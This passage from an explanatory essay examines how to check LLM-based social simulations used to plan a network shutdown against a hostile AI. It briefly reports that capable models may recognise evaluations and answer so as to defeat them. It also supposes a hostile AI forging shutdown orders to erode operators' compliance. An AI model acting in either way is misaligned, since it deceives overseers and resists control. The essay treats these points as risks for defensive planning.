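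Experts who know the setting do better. The campus emergency team found several errors in its simulated evacuation, but it also judged one version credible even though it left out the families, who made up much of the real crowd. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) suggests asking the people the agents represent, because they know from experience how others in their position behave. For the shutdown, that would mean asking the night-shift operators as well as their managers.

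Judgement is more reliable for rejecting a simulation than for approving one. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) turned such judgement into two quick tests, one for whether simulated opinions are logically consistent and one for whether they match what stakeholders expect. They tested nine language models on opinions about content moderation and fact-checking, and no model fully passed with any of the methods they used. A planner could run such tests in an afternoon and avoid spending months on agents that contradict themselves.

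### Fitting what is already known

Comparing a model with data can catch errors that experts miss, but many wrong models can fit the same data, as Koenen and colleagues showed for COVID-19. Agent-based modellers have an established remedy called pattern-oriented modelling, which *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) describes as part of the field's earlier practice. They check whether one model reproduces several patterns at once, at different levels. For example, simulated operators might have to match the overall compliance rate in past drills, each operator's response time, and the tendency of small companies to wait for large ones. A model that matches the compliance rate by luck is less likely to match all three.

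Language models may also repeat results from their training data, as the digital twins seemed to do with the default effect. Larooij and Törnberg see this as a serious risk whenever researchers validate agents against well-known social patterns.

Researchers can also check a simulation against too easy a target. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviewed 21 studies and found that most checked the average but fewer checked the spread. Those that did usually found less variety among the agents than among people. A simulation can match the average and still leave out a small minority that the plan depends on, as in the clean-up of household devices.

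### Changing the inputs and comparing models

Sensitivity analysis shows how much a simulation's result depends on each input. It can reveal a lot, as it did in the study that varied 19 inputs of CovidSim. Its main weakness is that it misses errors in inputs that are held fixed, and two of the most important errors in CovidSim were in such inputs.

With language models, planners have to vary the wording too. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) proposes four tiers of tests for a model's recommendation. The first repeats the question, and the second rephrases it or reverses the order of the options. The third adds reasonable detail to the situation, and the fourth moves to a broader or related situation. If a simulated minister orders a shutdown only when "shut down" comes first on the list, the order fails the second tier and the planner can skip the other two.

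The choice of language model matters as much as the wording. In one set of tests, the same design change shifted a measure of polarization by 76 percentage points with one leading model and by 1 point with another. A planner therefore has to repeat the sensitivity analysis for each model.

Cost may explain why so few researchers do this. Larooij and Törnberg consider a simple simulation with 100 agents, each interacting ten times per step for 100 steps. At OpenAI's lowest price in June 2025, one run cost about $5. Testing ten values of each of two inputs, with ten repetitions of every combination, takes 1,000 runs, or about $5,000. With a more capable model at $100 a run, the same test would cost $100,000. (Larooij and Törnberg give half a million, but $100,000 is the figure their own prices imply.) Whatever the price, each additional input tested at ten values multiplies the cost by ten.

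Comparing models can reveal errors that varying one model's inputs cannot, as long as different people built the models with different assumptions. Suppose two models each rank the wrong one of two plans first 30 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, their rankings will match 58 per cent of the time, and about 16 per cent of those matching rankings will be wrong. If they always make the same errors, their rankings will always match and still be wrong 30 per cent of the time.

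Many comparisons change only part of the simulation. *SocioVerse2* (2026) takes classic agent-based models and replaces the written rules with a language model that receives the same information and can take the same actions. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) compares rule-based agents with language-model agents in its own simulation, and compares results across Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus and GPT-5.5. These are useful tests of how the agents decide, but the simulated world stays the same. If a shutdown stops an attack too easily in that world, every version will overestimate how well a shutdown would work.

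Planning for an AI threat is harder still because language models may be both the threat and the source of the estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls the use of simulated experts to assess AI risk circular for this reason. It also warns that more capable models may recognise an evaluation and give answers that don't serve its purpose. Participants did not want to exclude simulated experts altogether, because human experts are scarce, but they asked for validation and human oversight.

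### A small human sample corrects a large simulation

The next check gives the same task to people and to the agents that represent them. Earlier comparisons showed large gaps between the two in AI races, crisis games and customer service. Such a gap can lower planners' confidence in the simulation, but if they know its size, they can also subtract it from the simulated results.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this statistical approach from "heuristic validation", in which researchers show that the agents resemble people in some respects and then treat them as substitutes. Hullman's blog post *Validating language models as study participants* criticises the usual form of this argument, in which researchers see a language model reproduce some human results and conclude that it can approximate behaviour across the whole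 field.

The best-known statistical method is prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It needs a large set of simulated answers and a small random sample of the same cases in which researchers also have the human answers. The corrected estimate is

simulated average for all cases + (human average − simulated average for the tested cases).

Suppose 90 per cent of 10,000 simulated operators comply with a shutdown order. The planners pick 100 of these cases at random and give the same order to the corresponding real operators. In those 100 cases, 88 per cent of the simulated operators comply, but only 60 per cent of the real ones do. The simulation therefore overestimates compliance by 28 percentage points in the tested cases, and the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 90 − 28 = 62 per cent.

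The correction changes the better plan from shutdown to hardening, because compliance of 62 per cent is below the threshold of 70. Shutdown now costs 20 + 38 = 58, compared with 50 for hardening.

Testing a hundred people leaves considerable uncertainty. If everyone who complied in the test also complied in the simulation, the corrected estimate has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 53 to 71 per cent. The true rate could therefore be just above the threshold, although hardening is clearly the better choice. Testing about 125 operators would lower the upper end of the interval to 70 per cent, if the rates stayed the same.

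The simulation adds little to this estimate. The 100 human answers alone would give 60 per cent, with an interval of about 50 to 70. Adding the 10,000 simulated operators improves its precision about as much as asking 19 more people would. If the simulation were no better than chance at predicting which operators comply, the corrected estimate would be less precise than one based on the human answers alone. Later versions of the method prevent this by giving a poor simulation less weight.

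The correction assumes that the 100 tested cases are a fair sample of the 10,000 and that people respond to the test as they would to a real order. The first assumption fails if the most reluctant companies decline to take part. The second fails if frightened operators comply more readily in a real crisis than in the test, or refuse because hospitals depend on their networks. The correction can't account for such differences because the sample contains no responses to a real order. If real compliance were 80 per cent, the correction would have moved the planners from the right plan to the wrong one.

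The correction also does not establish how strong the threat is. With compliance at 62 per cent, hardening is better only if the AI could do more than about 56 units of harm.

### Predicting what nobody has seen

Prediction is the hardest test to pass by accident, particularly if researchers publish their method and criteria beforehand. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) built language-model agents using human data from a small set of "seed" games. They registered a plan to predict how people would first play 1,500 new games, drawn at random from a larger population of games. On average, the agents predicted play better than standard game theory, than a model of how many steps ahead people think, and than language-model agents built without the human data.

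This is stronger evidence than a match with an old experiment, because nobody could have adjusted the agents to fit results that didn't exist yet. Planners could likewise build agents from several kinds of past emergency and test them on a new one. But the new games were related in structure to the seed games, and an AI attack might differ from a storm or an ordinary cyberattack in more important ways than the new games differed from the seed games.

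Even an accurate forecast may not show what a plan would do. *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* distinguishes whether a simulation's output matches what happened from whether the simulation captures the process that produced it. The paper notes that GPT-4's simulated results correlate strongly with real experimental effects, including some from after the model's training data ended. It also notes that simulated survey respondents fail other tests, and these findings can both be true because they answer different questions.

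Suppose 40 per cent of operators refuse an order to disconnect. In one model, they refuse because they fear lawsuits, and in another, because they doubt that the order is genuine. Both models could correctly predict 60 per cent compliance in the next drill, but only the first implies that a law protecting operators from lawsuits would help. To test whether it would, researchers would have to give that protection to some operators and not to others.

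Nobody can observe the outcome of a policy that a government didn't choose, which Luo and colleagues consider a fundamental obstacle for policy simulations.

### When the rules of a society are known

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, avoided this obstacle in its Ground Truth programme, which began in the late 2010s. Some teams built computer simulations of artificial societies and kept the rules secret. Other teams then studied these societies as social scientists would, by requesting data and running experiments. They had to explain what caused what, predict what would happen next, and prescribe interventions to improve the outcome. Because the organisers knew the rules and could run each society again, they could score all three tasks, including the effects of the interventions.

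Asmeret Naugle and colleagues analysed the results in 2022. They found some evidence that research teams did worse on more complex societies and better when they understood the causes, but no evidence that having more data improved performance. The programme included only a handful of societies and teams, so the analysis could have failed to detect a moderate benefit from data. Still, the finding should worry a planner who expects to learn how an attack would unfold by collecting enough incident logs.

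The programme tested the researchers' methods in artificial societies, and success there doesn't guarantee success in a real one. Failure is more informative, because if a method can't recover the rules of a world that a few programmers wrote, planners have little reason to trust it in a real country. A team planning for an AI attack could run a small version of this test. One group would simulate an attack with secret values for harm, compliance and delay, and another would try to choose the best plan using the alerts and reports that a government would receive.

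### Planning across many models

If several models pass the checks, planners don't have to pick one. Steven Bankes, then at RAND, argued in 1993 that people use models in two ways. A consolidative model combines what is known into a substitute for the real system, which its users hope to use for prediction. In exploratory modelling, researchers run many models consistent with the evidence to learn what follows from each set of assumptions. Exploratory modelling suits problems where researchers can't validate any one model.

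Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Bankes developed this into a method for choosing plans, now known as robust decision making. It works roughly as follows:

1. The planners and the people affected list the available plans, the uncertainties, the ways of calculating results and the measures of success.
2. A computer runs every plan under many combinations of the uncertain assumptions.
3. The planners look for the conditions under which each promising plan does badly.
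4. They design new or modified plans that do better under those conditions, often by waiting for a warning sign before committing to a course.
5. They run the new plans too, compare the remaining trade-offs and repeat the process if necessary.

The planners look for a plan that does acceptably well in most of the situations they can't rule out, rather than the plan that is best if the forecast is right. A common measure is regret, the difference between how well a plan does in a situation and how well the best available plan would do in the same situation.

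Language models could help with the first step by suggesting conditions that planners hadn't thought of. *LLM-Assisted Behavioural and Scenario Augmentation for Agent-Based Energy Adoption Models* (2026) uses them in this limited way. It turns their suggestions into explicit inputs, checks these with fixed rules, and uses a calibrated agent-based model for the calculations. It recommends treating the resulting scenarios as assumptions to explore, not as forecasts. A planner can then reject an odd suggestion without distrusting the whole simulation.

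### Regret in the shutdown example

Suppose the planners can't tell whether compliance is 0.9 or 0.5. With *h* at 100, shutdown costs 30 if compliance is 0.9 and 70 if it is 0.5, while hardening costs 50 either way. At 0.9, shutdown has a regret of 0 and hardening has a regret of 20. At 0.5, the regrets are reversed. Both plans have a worst regret of 20, so the planners can't use worst regret to choose between them.

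The third step shows that each plan fails because the planners commit before they know the compliance rate. They could instead order a sample of networks to disconnect, without warning, and then adopt whichever plan the result favours. If the trial and the delay cost 5, this staged plan costs 35 when compliance is high and 55 when it is low, so its regret is 5 in both cases.

Planners can disagree about whether this is worthwhile. If they are more than 75 per cent sure that compliance is 0.9, shutdown has the lower expected cost. At 90 per cent, for instance, the expected cost is 34 for shutdown and 37 for the staged plan. Choosing the staged plan then adds 3 points to the expected cost but avoids a one in ten chance of a regret of 20. Someone who trusts the probabilities may prefer shutdown, but the planners used regret to compare the plans because they had little basis for assigning probabilities.

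The trial also has to identify the right plan. If it points to the wrong plan one time in five, average regret rises from 5 to 9 and worst-case regret rises to 25, which is higher than for either original plan. A badly designed trial could therefore make the staged plan the least robust of the three.

Adding uncertainty about the threat changes the comparison between the two original plans:

| Harm *h* | Compliance *c* | Regret of shutdown | Regret of hardening |
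|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.9 | 0 | 14 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 20 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.9 | 0 | 30 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 50 | 0 |

Shutdown's worst regret is now 50 and hardening's is 30, so hardening is more robust. A single extreme case can decide this comparison, so planners have to justify the limits of the range as carefully as they would a forecast. Someone could bias the comparison towards shutdown by leaving out the strong AI, or towards hardening by adding a case in which hardly any operators comply.

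The method can fail badly if the true situation is outside the set that planners considered. Suppose the trial finds 90 per cent compliance, so the planners choose shutdown. The AI then attacks so fast that it does 80 per cent of its possible harm before the shutdown begins. With *h* at 100, the total loss is 107, including the trial, compared with 50 if they had chosen hardening. The planners had calculated a maximum regret of 5 because they had not included a long delay among the uncertainties, but the actual regret is 57.

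An AI that opposes the plan could also create a situation outside the set. After a successful trial, it might send operators forged shutdown orders until they stop believing real ones. Planners should add forgery to the list, but they can't list every response of an opponent that may be looking for what they left out. A large number of runs may hide this problem, because even a thousand runs that vary only harm and compliance include no forged orders.

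### Adding a margin

Engineers handle incomplete knowledge more simply, by using a safety factor. They might design a beam to carry twice the load they expect, which is a safety factor of two. Planners could apply the same idea to simulated people by asking how wrong the simulation can be before the plan fails.

In the shutdown example, 10 per cent of simulated operators refuse the order, and shutdown stops being the better plan if more than 30 per cent refuse. In the test of 100 operators, the simulation predicted that 12 per cent would refuse, but 40 per cent did, which is 3.3 times as many. Multiplying the 10 per cent by the same ratio gives 33 per cent refusals, or 67 per cent compliance. The earlier estimate was 62 per cent because it assumed that the simulation misses a fixed number of percentage points rather than a fixed proportion of refusals. Both estimates are below the 70 per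 cent compliance needed for shutdown to be the better plan.

Choosing the factor is difficult. Engineers can base theirs on many tests and failures of similar structures, but planners have few comparable records for simulated people. A factor of two could be too small, because in the records they do have, the best-informed simulated copies of real people exaggerated the effects in psychology experiments by a median factor of 4.9.

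Margins for error also distort the choice if planners apply them to only one plan. With 33 per cent refusals, shutdown costs 53, so hardening still looks better at 50. But the 50 assumes that hardening leaves only a fifth of the harm. If it leaves three-tenths, hardening costs 60, and a planner who allowed for error only in the human behaviour would have chosen the worse plan.

### Proposals for using simulations in policy

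Several proposals would make the required evidence depend on how people intend to use the result. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that stronger claims need stronger audits. A follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), sets out the checks for each kind of claim. For an exploratory finding, researchers should check whether it depends on the prompt, the random starting point or the language model. To claim a mechanism, they should also test other plausible designs. Claims about policy require wider coverage and greater precision.

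*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) is more restrictive and treats such simulations only as a way to generate hypotheses and try out experiments before running them in the field.

*Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that researchers have no agreed way to validate these simulations and seldom share methods across disciplines. It recommends that they spend less effort on new simulators and more on shared benchmarks, open data and repeatable evaluation procedures. Benchmarks based on ordinary behaviour wouldn't show how people respond to an AI attack, but they could give planners a record of how large simulation errors usually are, which they need to choose a safety factor.

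Luo and colleagues focus on who has power over the simulation, and propose three preconditions for letting large simulations of society inform policy. First, officials should not treat a simulation of marginalised people as a neutral technical result, because the data may reflect past discrimination. Second, the people being simulated should help choose the scenarios and the measures of success, not just comment at the end. Third, someone must be accountable for each important choice, and people harmed by a decision need a way to contest it.

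The third precondition includes independent validation, which matters in planning for an AI threat because an AI company that simulates the public's response to a shutdown of its own data centres has an interest in the result. Under Luo and colleagues' rule, the company could pay for the simulation but not control the validation. They also warn that an imperfect simulation can gain authority once it enters the official record, and that later modellers may calibrate their own models to it. A few years on, modellers could mistake a guess of 90 per cent compliance for data.

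These preconditions would make a simulation fairer and easier to challenge, but an independent reviewer would still have no AI catastrophe to compare it with. The preconditions can also conflict with security. Luo and colleagues point out that a simulation of a crowd could help an attacker maximize harm, and a detailed account of which operators would refuse a shutdown could help an AI in the same way. Planners might have to publish only the methods and the size of the known errors, and let the operators' representatives examine the full model in private.

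*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) describes serious wargaming as a way for experts to explore the strategic implications of decisions and learn from experience. This requires less of a language model than predicting what a rival will do. If officials want to move from exploration to prediction, a safety case of the kind some researchers want would put the burden of proof on them. For the shutdown, the safety case would have to state which decision depends on the simulation, which checks the simulation passed, and what result would make the officials stop using it.

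### Acting before validation is possible

An official could fairly object that the evidence these standards require will arrive too late. Li and colleagues, who worked with the campus emergency team, observe that policymakers often have to act when nobody can predict a policy's specific effects. Many of the industry insiders in Curi's article expected to have little time. While a government waits for a validated simulation, it keeps its present arrangements, which nobody has validated either.

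The objection is a good argument for acting early, but it doesn't make the simulation's figure more reliable. If planners have no evidence that simulated operators behave like real ones, they should treat compliance of 0.5 and 0.9 as both possible, as they would have without the simulation. They shouldn't rule out 0.5 because an unchecked simulation produced 0.9. They can calculate regret from the full range in a few minutes.

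Planners can also start preparing before they finish checking. Asking 100 operators to respond to a realistic order might take weeks, while hardening a country's critical systems would take years. A government could begin with the systems whose failure would kill people soonest, run the test at the same time, and decide how much further to go when the results come in. If it can, it should postpone the decision that would be hardest to undo, such as giving up on hardening because simulated operators obeyed.
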